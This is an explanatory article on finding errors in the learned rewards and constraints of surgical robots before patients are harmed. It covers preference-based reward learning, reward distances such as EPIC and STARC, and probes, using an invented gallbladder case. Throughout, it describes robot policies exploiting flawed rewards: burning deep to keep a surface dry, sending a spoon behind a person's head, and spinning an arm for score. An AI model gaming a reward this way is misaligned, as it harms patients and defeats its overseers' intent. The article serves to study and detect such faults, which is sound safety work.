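# Detecting errors in the learned rewards and constraints of surgical robots before a patient is harmed

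## Surgical robots that learn what to aim for and what to avoid

A surgical robot holds and moves instruments inside a patient's body. Surgeons directly control most of the robots now in hospitals from a console, and the robots add steadiness and reach. Research groups are building robots that make some movements on their own, and many of these learn to do so from data instead of following steps written by an engineer. A robot can also learn from data a score that ranks one way of operating above another and a boundary that its instruments must not cross. If the score or the boundary is wrong, the robot may pass every ordinary test and still injure someone. Finding such errors before anyone is hurt is a problem for machine learning, safety engineering and surgery.

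### The parts of a learning robot

A policy is the program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained policies of a common kind for the da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot. At each instant, the policy receives one picture from the endoscope (the camera inside the body), another from a small camera on the instrument, and a label for the task. It outputs a short displacement, a rotation and a jaw angle for the instrument, and nobody can tell from these numbers why the instrument moved as it did.

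Developers train a policy in one of two ways, or a mixture of both. The first, imitation learning, starts from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person, usually a surgeon, doing the task. In the simplest form of imitation learning, the training program feeds the policy each recorded picture, compares the policy's movement with the one the person made, and adjusts the policy to reduce the difference. This process does not score the result of the operation.

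Reinforcement learning does need a score. A reward function is a rule that scores the robot's behaviour, and training seeks behaviour with a high score: the policy makes an attempt, the reward function scores it, and the training program shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected total

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

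where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the movement and $r$ is the reward. This can take millions of attempts, which rules out patients, so the attempts happen in a simulator, a program that computes how instruments and tissue would move. One simulator for surgical tasks, ORBIT-Surgical, runs thousands of copies of a scene at once on a single graphics card, according to Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*. The same review notes that current simulators do not routinely model bleeding or smoke.

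A constraint is a limit that the robot must respect whatever the reward says, such as a maximum force or a region it may not enter. The usual mathematical version adds a condition to the search for the best policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

$c$ is a cost, for instance 1 for every step that an instrument spends in a forbidden region, and $d$ is the allowance. The condition limits only the average cost per operation, so with $d=0.01$, a policy passes if it stays out of the region in 999 operations and spends ten steps inside it in the thousandth. For a structure that one touch can ruin, developers want a limit that holds at every step, and they usually enforce it with a filter that changes a forbidden movement before the robot makes it.

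The alternative is to include safety in the reward as a penalty. Most surgical reward functions do this by taking a weighted sum of success, speed and gentleness. A policy can then make up for a safety penalty by scoring higher on the other terms, and Shahid and colleagues observe that the resulting policies frequently give up safety for speed.

### Where data takes over from the engineer

Engineers can write a reward by hand when the task is simple enough. Renedo-Alonso, Sánchez-Margallo and colleagues (2026) did so in *Adaptive Control of the Redundant Axis of a Surgical Robot* for an arm that holds the camera in keyhole surgery and tilts out of the way when the surgeon or nurse comes close. They wrote two versions of the reward and trained a policy on each. Engineers can check a handwritten reward like this by reading it term by term.

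A reward for cutting living tissue is harder to write as a formula. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021), a position paper without experiments, gives the example of a robot rewarded for putting a cup of water in the right place. That reward does nothing to stop the robot from spilling water over electronics on the way, because the designer either didn't think of the electronics or took it for granted that the robot would keep them dry. Surgeons also take many such requirements for granted, so developers turn to a learned reward, which is a reward function fitted to data.

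Surgical robots can learn a reward function from demonstrations. A program searches for a function under which the recorded behaviour scores better than the alternatives, but many functions will usually meet that condition. If surgeons always slow down near a duct and keep their distance from it, a reward for slowness and a reward for distance fit the recordings equally well, but only the reward for distance protects the duct when the robot has a reason to approach it slowly.

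Comparisons are another. A surgeon watches two recordings, A and B, and picks the better one. The program then fits a reward $R$ so as to predict such choices, commonly with the formula

$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}.$$

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.3, the predicted chance that a surgeon picks A is about 67%. Fitting $R$ means adjusting it until the predictions match the surgeons' real choices as closely as possible. $R$ cannot reflect anything the surgeons could not see in the recordings, except by accident.

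Software can also supply the reward in place of a surgeon. A vision-language model, which developers train on pictures paired with text, can answer a question such as whether the gripper has closed on the needle, and the answer can serve as the reward. *Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation* (2026) applies feedback from such models to surgical tasks. It cites SARM, a 2025 reward model that follows a long robot task stage by stage. Such a progress model estimates how much of the task is complete. Developers can use the estimate to filter demonstrations, keeping the stretches where the task advances and dropping those where it stalls. This filtering adds a learned judgement to imitation learning, which otherwise has no reward. If the model scores a surgeon's pause to look for the duct as a stall, the filtering would remove the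 pause from the training data, and the policy would not learn to stop and look.

A learned constraint is a limit that a program infers from data, usually recordings of demonstrations that everyone assumes to be safe, though experience in a simulator can also be used. Renedo-Alonso and colleagues describe a method by Fan and colleagues for cutting away damaged tissue while sparing blood vessels and healthy tissue, without a map of them beforehand. The program learns the shape of the boundary around the forbidden tissue. When the policy proposes a movement that would cross the boundary, the method removes the part of the movement that points through it and keeps the part that runs along it, so the tool slides past. If the learned shape leaves out a vessel, the tool can go straight through that vessel.

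### How far autonomy has come

Researchers grade surgical robots on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon does everything | Manual control |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon controls the robot continuously | da Vinci |
| 2, task autonomy | The robot carries out a preset action for one task | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet along a plan the surgeon sets |
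| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot plans for the individual patient and acts under supervision | TSolution One, which mills bone for joint implants |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot carries out a procedure of several steps with partial oversight | None cleared in the United States by the end of 2023 |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot carries out the whole procedure alone | None |

Autonomy levels are assigned inconsistently. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) puts robotic bone milling at Level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* puts it at Level 4, together with laser eye surgery. A high level also does not imply that the robot learned anything. Lee and colleagues reviewed surgical robots that the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, cleared between 2015 and December 2023, and placed 42 of 49 at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3.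 The three at Level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. Only two of the 49 had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions, for jobs such as moving the camera and measuring distances.

The broadest review of surgical robots that learn is by Shahid and colleagues, published in August 2026. It includes 220 studies and reports the same three FDA-cleared systems at Level 3, but no case of a robot operating autonomously by reinforcement learning in a living human. It estimates that 65–70% of the studies took place only in simulation, and that fewer than 3% of applied studies use explicit safety methods, such as constrained training and formal verification.

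Those figures are somewhat uncertain. In one passage, the review gives 220 as its total number of references, including guidance documents, so the number of studies is probably lower. The systematic search ended in May 2025, with a few later additions. The 3% is the reviewers' impression, and a table in the same review puts one of these methods alone, control barrier functions, at 3–5%. The order of magnitude is still believable. Far more of the studies, perhaps a fifth to a quarter, rely on a simple cut-off that halts the robot when the force gets too high, which does nothing about heat.

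Later news reports describe little change. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, September 2026) reports that surgeons still control operations in hospitals. Humanoid robots removed a gallbladder from a pig that summer, but people controlled them remotely (ACS, *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery*, 2026). Software that recognises tissue is closer to use in patients than software that decides how to cut it. ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* describes an eye-surgery robot that guides its arms by using AI to identify tissue, and an earlier version of the robot has had a first trial in people.

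### The best-known system has no reward

The most prominent autonomous robot for soft tissue is SRT-H, from Johns Hopkins University. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on eight gallbladders removed from pigs, and it clipped and cut the duct and artery of each without human help. SRT-H learned by imitation and optimises no reward. Shahid and colleagues warn against counting it as reinforcement learning.

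*SRT-H* (2025) has two policies. The upper one takes the scene as input and produces a task instruction, a corrective instruction (for example, to move the left gripper closer) and a flag that selects between them. The lower one turns the selected instruction into movement. According to the project page, the people collecting data for the corrections deliberately put the robot into a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then recorded the recovery.

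Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026) published the training data in *ImitateCholec*. The dataset contains more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, about 20 hours in all, divided into 17 small tasks. Two research assistants without clinical roles performed the demonstrations after a surgical resident trained them. To reuse each organ, they used clips that did not latch and stopped the scissors before the blades closed, making the real cut only in the last repetition. The team filled in the rest of the closing motion by interpolation. They excluded about 10% of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct.

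A robot like this has no reward, so it cannot exploit an error in one. Its standard for good surgery comes entirely from the choice of demonstrations, and the missing tenth of the organs is the same kind of gap that causes problems for learned rewards. Detecting errors in learned rewards for surgery is therefore largely a problem for future systems. One reason to expect such systems is that policies trained by imitation tend to fail in situations the demonstrations do not cover, and reinforcement learning lets a policy practise in those situations. At least one group has also laid some groundwork by fitting a reward to imperfect demonstrations of cutting with electric heat.

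### An invented case: the gallbladder and the bile duct

An example makes the possible errors concrete. The robot in it does not exist, and its numbers are made up.

The operation is the removal of a gallbladder. The surgeon has already clipped and cut its duct and artery, which is the part SRT-H practised on pigs. The robot uses a small, electrically heated hook to burn through the tissue that still joins the gallbladder to the liver, while a second instrument pulls the gallbladder away. The bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut and has to stay whole, is close to where the robot starts. The nearest real experiment may be one in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, where an autonomous system assisted with the same step on an artificial model, but a human was the primary surgeon.

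The invented robot learned its reward from surgeons, who watched pairs of half-minute recordings from earlier operations and chose the better one in each pair. The developers fitted the reward to these choices with the formula above. The reward is high for steady progress, a dry surface and an undamaged gallbladder. To protect the duct, the developers used a learned constraint instead. A program analysed demonstrations that everyone assumed were safe, found that the hot tip never came within 3 millimetres of the duct, and made that distance the limit. They then trained the policy in a simulator to earn a high reward within that limit.

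To judge the result, a tester needs a harm measure, a physical measure of injury that depends on neither the reward nor the constraint. The natural choice here is heat dose, which combines how hot a piece of tissue became with how long it stayed hot.

### Four ways it can go wrong

The reward may omit a harm. A liver surface that does not bleed looks like good work on video, and surgeons preferred recordings that showed one. More heat gives a drier surface, so the policy learns to linger, which stops all the bleeding but burns deep into the liver. The surgeons could not see the depth of a burn, so the reward does not penalize it, and the constraint does not apply because the tip is nowhere near the bile duct. Shahid and colleagues list a cruder failure of this kind, in which a policy makes violent jerks that satisfy a reward for covering distance but damage the tissue.

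A reward can also be right on familiar cases and wrong on others. Suppose the recordings came from patients with thin, soft gallbladders, where the correct layer to cut is pale and smooth, and the fitted reward gives high scores for exposing pale, smooth tissue. In a patient with years of inflammation, scar tissue is also pale and smooth, and it may lead into the liver. Surgeons would have given a recording of that dissection a low score, but they were never shown one. This difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets later is called distribution shift. Chen and colleagues deliberately tested their cutting policies under distribution shift, using pig gallbladders in which the duct and the artery had changed places or were only partly exposed.

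The third fault is in the constraint, which may be too loose. Surgeons in the recordings worked up to 3 millimetres from the duct but never closer, and near that limit they used only brief taps at low power. The program learned the distance limit but not the limits on power and duration. A policy that holds a hot tip 3.1 millimetres from the duct for ten seconds therefore satisfies the constraint but burns the duct. This is a fault in the constraint rather than the reward because the developers relied on the constraint to protect the duct.

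The policy may fail even when the reward and constraint are sound. For example, smoke could cover the view for two seconds, the robot's estimate of the duct's position could drift by 4 millimetres, and the hook could touch the duct. Replaying the run with the true positions would give a low reward and a clear violation of the constraint, because both rules were correct and the robot failed to follow them.

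These faults need different repairs, so a tester has to tell them apart. The tester can take a run that the harm measure classifies as injurious, find a harmless run on the same patient, and compute the reward of both. If, for example, the deep burn scores 8.4 and the careful run 7.9, the reward is wrong, and repeating the comparison on ordinary patients shows whether it is wrong everywhere or only on unusual anatomy. If the injury is to the duct, the tester can check the constraint. If the robot burned the duct while staying within the permitted region, the region is too large. When the injurious run earns a lower reward than the harmless one and also violates the constraint, the fault is in the policy or its observations, and more training may fix it. If the reward omits a harm, more training makes the problem worse, because a more skilful policy gets the undeserved score more reliably.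 Real failures will often combine these faults. For example, a loose constraint does little damage as long as the reward happens to keep the robot far from the limit, so it may go unnoticed until someone improves the policy.

### Harm that appears days later

That procedure assumes someone knows which runs did harm. But an operation can look successful when the recording ends, and the harm may take days to appear. For example, a burn may leave the wall of the bile duct closed but dying, and bile leaks into the abdomen only when the dead tissue gives way. A scar may also form and slowly narrow the duct.

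The delay introduces errors into the data from which the robot learned. Surgeons who compared recordings may have preferred one whose patient later returned with a leak. A demonstration may count as safe only because nobody followed up with the patient, and a single such recording can widen what a learned constraint allows. Test results have the same problem, because a success rate records what the team could see when the robot stopped. An organ on a laboratory bench has no blood flow and will never heal or leak, so testing on one cannot reveal the delayed injury either.

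Taking more measurements during the operation is of limited help. Shahid and colleagues point out that the usual measures (completion time, path length, smoothness of force, success or failure) have not been validated as proxies for patient outcomes. They cite a systematic review by Younes and colleagues in which performance measures in robotic surgery rarely correlated with outcomes such as blood loss and leaks. A harm measure such as heat dose is closer to the injury, but it is still a proxy, and researchers have to establish what dose a duct survives by studying animals or following up patients.

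### Where an error could come to light

Testers can start checking the learned reward before any policy exists. They can compute it on recordings held out of training and see whether its ranking of them matches surgeons' rankings or, better, the patients' later health. This requires few resources and endangers nobody. But the recordings contain only human surgery, so the test may miss errors in how the reward scores things that a trained policy might do but no surgeon ever did, such as lingering over the liver with a hot hook.

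Developers can expose that behaviour in simulation, where they can train the policy against the reward for as long as they like, inspect what it has learned to do, and search for the rare patient it would harm. They can find only the harms that the simulator's physics covers, so a simulator that computes the position of the hook but not the spread of heat will miss the deep burn every time.

Trials on artificial models, ex vivo organs and live animals test the robot under real rather than simulated physics, and sensors in the tissue can record a heat dose that cameras don't show. These trials are slow and expensive, so a team can run only dozens of them, perhaps hundreds, and will most likely miss a fault that affects one patient in five thousand.

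The last chance to catch an error is during the operation. A monitor is software that watches the robot and warns the surgeon or stops the machine. If it acts in time, it can still prevent an injury after every earlier check has failed. In the gallbladder case, it has to forecast the temperature at the duct, because tissue stays hot for a while after the current stops and the heat keeps spreading. An alarm triggered only when the duct reaches a dangerous temperature comes too late.

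## Checking a learned reward on recorded operations

The earliest checks on a learned reward can be done without a robot, using recordings of past operations and an independent judgement of how good each one was. The tester can count how often the reward scores the better of two recordings higher, measure how much it differs from a reward that people trust more, and change one feature of a scene to see whether the score changes as it should.

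### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The most common check repeats the training task on new material. The developers keep some of the surgeons' comparisons out of training, and the tester counts how often the reward gives the higher score to the recording the surgeon preferred. The formula given earlier for predicting a surgeon's choice is the Bradley-Terry model. In a recording of many steps, the score $R_\theta(A)$ is the sum of the rewards at each step, and training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimise

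$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{(A,B)}\log\frac{e^{R_\theta(A)}}{e^{R_\theta(A)}+e^{R_\theta(B)}},$$

where $A$ is the preferred recording in each pair. The pair with scores of 2.0 and 1.3 in the earlier example adds 0.40 to the loss if the surgeon chose the first recording, and 1.10 if the surgeon chose the second. Accuracy is cruder, since it counts only whether the right recording came out ahead.

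The number of pairs can overstate the evidence, because 60 recordings make 1,770 pairs that are not independent of each other. If clips from one patient appear in both the training and test pairs, the reward may also do well because it has fitted to that patient's anatomy. A careful tester holds out whole patients, and preferably whole surgeons and hospitals.

In *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery*, Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024) applied this method to cutting with electric heat. The robot had to find the point where a flap of tissue was attached to the surface beneath it and move the hot tool there. A depth camera captured the scene as a point cloud, which a separate network compressed into 256 numbers. The reward took these numbers and the position of the tool tip as input.

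A program generated the demonstrations in a simulator, and no surgeon took part. The program made 30 attempts for each of 60 arrangements of the tissue, sending the tool sometimes to the attachment point and sometimes to a random place. The team ranked the attempts with a handwritten formula whose value rises as the tool gets closer to the attachment point. Training used only the rankings, so the team could test how well the learned reward recovered the formula.

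The learned reward agreed with the formula on 77% of held-out pairs, and on 87% in a simpler task with two spheres instead of tissue. Policies trained on the learned rewards succeeded in about 80% of simulated attempts at either task. Policies trained on the formula itself succeeded in almost 90% of attempts at the tissue task and 85% at the sphere task. Accuracy was a poor guide to how many comparisons were enough. On the tissue task, a reward fitted to 407 pairs was 79% accurate and one fitted to 815 pairs was 76% accurate, yet the team reports needing 815 pairs for policies to succeed 80% of the time.

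The policy then controlled a physical robot working on beef muscle and succeeded in five of seven trials; in the other two, the tool stopped short. The compression network had learned from simulated tissue and reconstructed the real tissue badly, a problem that held-out pairs from the simulator could not have revealed. The trials also provide little evidence of how well the reward would judge cutting. The learned policy only brought the tool to the attachment point, where a hand-coded side-to-side movement did the cutting, and neither the formula nor the learned reward had a term for heat.

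### What 94% accuracy can hide

The gallbladder example shows how a missing heat term affects this test. Let $x$ be the share of the attached area that the robot clears in half a minute, and $h$ the heat dose to the liver, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The true score is $x-2h$. The surgeons could not see the heat, so the learned score is just $x$. In the recordings, $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $h$ between 0 and 0.1, because surgeons keep the heat low.

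The two scores rank a pair differently only when one recording is ahead on area by less than twice its extra heat. That happens in about 6% of random pairs, so the learned reward is about 94% accurate.

Even this figure holds only if someone measured the heat and labelled the held-out pairs by the true score. If surgeons label them from the same kind of video instead, they again choose by area, and the learned reward scores 100%. A test can find a harm only if its labels reflect that harm, which is a reason to base the labels on a harm measure or on the patients' later health.

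With such labels, the tester can also see which pairs produce the errors. Among pairs whose cleared areas differ by less than 0.02, accuracy drops to about 55%, close to chance. Comparing recordings that match on the obvious measure of success is an easy way to find out what else affects the reward.

### Why a low error permits a bad policy

Suppose the robot can finish operating on a new patient in two ways. It can clear everything with a lot of heat ($x=1.0$, $h=0.8$) or clear slightly less with little heat ($x=0.9$, $h=0.1$). The learned reward is higher for the first, 1.0 to 0.9, so the policy chooses it. The true scores are −0.6 and 0.7, so the regret is 1.3. No recording in the data can have a true score below −0.2, so the policy does worse than the surgeons did in any recording.

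Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch: the reward has a low error on the data, but the policy that maximises it has a high regret. They measure the error as the average gap between the learned and the true reward over the training data, as a fraction of the true reward's range. Regret also runs from 0 to 1. They prove that a sufficiently low error does guarantee a low regret, provided that the data include every possible movement in every possible situation. Lukas Fluri, in a summary on the forum LessWrong, gives the level that suffices to keep the regret below $L$:

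$$\epsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{range}J}{\operatorname{range}R}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The range of $J$ is the difference in total true reward between the best and worst policies, and the range of $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest true reward for one step. $D(s,a)$ is the share of the data in which the robot makes movement $a$ in situation $s$.

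The limit on the average error depends on how rare the rarest combination of situation and movement is in the data. The first two factors multiply to at most $1/\sqrt{2}$. With a million combinations, the rarest makes up at most a millionth of the data, so keeping the regret below 0.1 requires an average error below about 0.00000007. Surgery has far more than a million combinations, so the error would have to be even smaller. A better proof could raise the limit by at most a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

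Real tests fix the acceptable average error in advance, say at 1%. A learned reward can pass such a test even if it gives the top score to everything a harmful policy does, as long as that policy's situations and movements make up less than 1% of the data and the reward is exactly right everywhere else. Its average error is then below 1%, but no policy scores higher on it than the harmful one.

More recordings may not solve this. If at least a hundred harmful policies have no combination of situation and movement in common, their shares of the recorded data cannot add up to more than 100%, so at least one policy gets 1% or less, however many operations are recorded. Penalising a policy during training for straying from a trusted one is a common precaution, but it does not remove the problem in general.

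These worst-case results all show that a bad reward with low error exists, but not that training will produce it. Fluri points out that neural networks often do better than the worst case. The gallbladder example is worse in one respect, because its recordings contain no heat dose above 0.1. Even zero error on those recordings would guarantee nothing about the reward at a dose of 0.8.

### Spurious cues

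Experiments show that ordinary training can produce such rewards. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained rewards on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. They labeled the comparisons using each task's true reward, so the labels contained no human error.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
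|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the poor policy trained on it higher than the good one, so the fault was in the reward, not in the policy's training.

In the feeding robot example, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The reward should have depended on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the learned reward used the signed difference, which keeps improving as the spoon moves past the mouth. The policy therefore directed the spoon toward the space behind the person's head. The two measures almost always agreed in the recordings, so held-out comparisons could not distinguish between them. A cue is called spurious if it accompanies good performance in the data but is not what makes the performance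 good. The signed difference and the pale, smooth tissue in the gallbladder example are both spurious cues.

Tien and colleagues also removed the food from the feeding reward's inputs but kept the spoon. The robot then brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted inputs still succeeded 99% of the time, so information about the food was needed to learn the reward but not to perform the task. A reward based only on the surface of the liver has the same problem with deep burns.

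Adding noise to the preferences made the policies worse, but the rewards' accuracy stayed high. In one comparison, rewards that were 99.5% accurate led to worse behaviour than rewards that were 98.5% accurate and had learned from less data. When accuracies are this high, a tester cannot use them even to choose between two candidate rewards.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A tester can compare the learned reward directly with a second reward instead of counting correct choices. Subtracting one from the other does not work, because rewards that look different can produce the same behaviour. For example, the best policy stays the same if every reward is doubled, or if the robot gains reward for approaching the gallbladder and loses a corresponding amount for moving away. The general form of this second change, called potential shaping, adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward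 for moving from situation $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function that scores situations.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that ignores both changes, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC. The first step replaces each reward with a corrected version in which any shaping cancels out:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

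The capital letters inside the brackets stand for situations and movements drawn at random. The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen set of test cases, and turns it into a distance:

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The result is 0 if the corrected rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are perfectly negatively correlated.

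If each half-minute of the gallbladder operation counts as a single step, there is no shaping to remove, and the distance depends only on the correlation between $x$ and $x-2h$. Over the recorded range of $h$, from 0 to 0.1, the correlation is 0.98 and the distance is about 0.10. If the tester lets $h$ run from 0 to 1, the correlation falls to 0.45, the distance rises to 0.53, and accuracy on comparisons drops from 94% to about 65%. Neither reward changes between the two tests, so whether the learned reward looks nearly right or badly wrong depends only on the choice of test cases.

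Gleave and colleagues built a reward to show that a test can miss an error in places the test movements rarely reach. In a simulated maze, it equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on the movements of an expert, who never goes near the spot, and 0.017 on random movements. On a mixture of expert and random movements, which does reach the spot, the distance was 0.397. On random movements, the flawed reward even scored closer to the true reward than one learned from comparisons, which had a distance of 0.069 but trained good policies. Recordings of surgeons are expert movements, the kind on which this error was hardest to detect.

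EPIC comes with a guarantee that makes the condition precise. If $K$ times the share of each transition in the test cases is at least its share in the behaviour of the best policy for either reward, then the regret is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}},$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward. A policy that uses a heat dose absent from the test cases has no such $K$, however large, and the guarantee lapses. It is also loose: with $K=10$, it multiplies the distance by 160 before the size of the reward and the length of the task come in.

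Tien and colleagues found the same dependence in rewards from ordinary training. Rewards learned from noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than those learned from clean preferences when measured on the data used to fit them, but further from it when measured on the situations that the policies went on to visit.

EPIC averages over random combinations of situations, many of them physically impossible, for which a learned reward can return meaningless numbers. DARD, a later distance from *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), uses knowledge of how the world responds to movements to avoid judging rewards so far from their training data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) extends this work to samples that contain few of the possible transitions.

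*STARC* (2023) introduced a family of distances with stronger guarantees. One of them removes every difference that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, scales both rewards to the same size, and takes half the remaining gap. It is 0 only if two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 only if they rank them in opposite order. A small value is necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case regret. EPIC lacks this property and can be close to 1 for two rewards that rank all policies identically. However, STARC requires a model of how the world responds to each movement. For surgery, that means a model of tissue, and errors in the model carry over into the distance.

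### What can stand in for the true reward

Each of these distances compares a learned reward with a second reward, but nobody has the true reward for removing a gallbladder. Gleave and colleagues suggest two substitutes. Developers can fit a reference reward to a much larger set of human judgements and use it to test rewards fitted to smaller sets. If the reference is within 0.05 of the true reward, a learned reward at distance 0.10 from the reference is at most 0.15 from the true reward. Developers can also train several rewards with different methods or data and see which ones cluster together, assuming that a large cluster is more likely to be right.

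Both substitutes fail if the rewards share the same errors. Ten rewards fitted to surgeons' judgements of video will agree closely, but none will account for the depth of a burn. For surgery, a better reference is a partial one built from the harm measure, such as area cleared minus a penalty for the heat dose recorded by sensors in bench tissue. The factor of 2 in the example sets how much cleared area a unit of heat is worth. This is a medical judgement, and surgeons may disagree about it.

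### What demonstrations leave open

A reward learned from demonstrations is harder to check than one learned from comparisons, because demonstrations show only what the surgeon chose, not how the surgeon ranks the alternatives. Gleave and colleagues give an example in which a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the program learns to rank C above B. The robot still chooses correctly whenever A is available. In surgery, A could be dissecting in the correct layer, B stopping to call the surgeon, and C continuing to cut through scar tissue. If every demonstration comes from a patient with a clear layer, both rankings fit the demonstrations equally well, and the error first appears in a patient without one.

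A policy's good performance is weak evidence that the reward learned alongside it is sound. In the maze experiments, two rewards learned from demonstrations were far from the true one, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78 on random movements. The policies trained alongside these rewards still had returns of about −5, as good as training on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the same learned rewards had returns of −27 and −31.

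Learning from demonstrations also requires an assumption about how the demonstrator's behaviour follows from what they want. A program may assume that surgeons always choose the best movement, or that they usually do and make small mistakes more often than large ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what happens when this assumption is slightly wrong. It measures the resulting error with a STARC distance, on which two unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. For the usual assumptions, if there is any mistake in the discount factor or in how the world is assumed to respond to movements, however small, the learned reward cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

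A learned reward that fits the demonstrations can still mislead a robot trained with a different discount factor from the one used to fit the reward. Suppose the robot can either cut straight away or expose the duct first and then cut. Any reward can be changed so that exposing the duct subtracts 99 points and the next step adds 100. For a surgeon with a discount factor of 0.99, the change is worth $-99+0.99\times100=0$, so behaviour stays the same and no demonstration can reveal the change. With a factor of 0.95, it is worth $-99+95=-4$. If developers fit the reward with the first factor and train the robot with the second, the robot may skip exposing the duct. Scaling up both numbers can make the effect arbitrarily large, even when the two factors are almost equal.

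Skalse and Abate illustrate mistakes about the world with two rewards on a grid. If movements slip sideways at random, the two rewards are equivalent and both favour going right. If every movement lands where intended, one favours going right and the other left.

Some assumptions matter less, such as how consistently the demonstrator picks the better movement. One common model has a parameter for this, and setting it wrong does not harm the ranking of policies. These are again worst-case results, and limiting the program to a small family of plausible rewards may exclude the bad ones if the true reward belongs to the family. Skalse and Abate also suggest combining demonstrations with other data. Comparisons that include bad outcomes would resolve the scar tissue case.

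### Changing one feature at a time

In a probe, the tester changes one feature, holds everything else fixed and watches how the reward's score responds. In the gallbladder example, the tester keeps $x$ at 0.9 and raises $h$ from 0.1 to 0.8. The true score falls from 0.7 to −0.7 but the learned score stays at 0.9, which reveals a fault that was not apparent from the accuracy of 94%.

When a reward has many inputs, a program can compute how strongly the score responds to a small change in each. Tien and colleagues did this for the robot that had to reach a target but instead folded its arm and spun. The reward rose as the arm moved away from the target along one axis. It also rose slightly with joint speed, because fast movement and good performance were weakly correlated in the data. Spinning produced speeds far outside the recorded range, so even this small slope added up to a large score.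 A tester should therefore multiply each slope by the largest change a policy could cause in that input, not the largest change in the recordings.

A tester who makes only small changes can also miss a fault. Moving the feeding robot's spoon slightly closer to the mouth from the front raises both the true and the learned reward. To find the fault, the tester has to move the spoon past the mouth, where the learned reward keeps rising.

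Probes on video are harder to run, because a tester can't directly change the heat applied in a recording. A tester can recolour scar tissue in a picture and check that the score doesn't follow the colour, although the edited picture may be unlike anything in the training data. For heat, the tester could burn two pieces of bench tissue to different depths while keeping their surfaces similar. If the two look identical on camera, the reward must give them the same score, and further training on video won't change that. The reward needs another input, such as a temperature sensor.

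Removing misleading inputs is a less reliable repair. It greatly improved the reaching robot but did not help the feeding robot, whose reward needed the misleading input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

### A short exam for a reward

In *Value Alignment Verification* (2021), Brown and colleagues studied how few questions a person must ask a robot to establish that it shares their objective. In the simplest setting, the reward is a weighted sum of features that the tester knows. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the tester can drop any question whose answer follows from the answers to the others.

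Two trades can reveal much about a reward of the form $ax-bh$, where $x$ is cleared area and $h$ is heat. The robot should refuse 0.1 more heat to clear 0.15 more area, which requires $b>1.5a$, and accept the same heat to clear 0.25 more area, which requires $b<2.5a$. A reward that passes both tests must have positive $a$ and $b$, so it favors cleared area, penalizes heat, and has a ratio $b/a$ near the correct value of 2. The learned reward $x$ fails the first test because it leads the robot to accept both trades.

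The test can be this short only if the features that determine the reward are known. A neural network that also responds to the paleness of the tissue can pass both questions and still assign a higher reward to cutting into a scar than to avoiding it. In surgery, a test like this is useful for catching known faults, and each fault found later can be made into a new question.

### Scores on recorded failures

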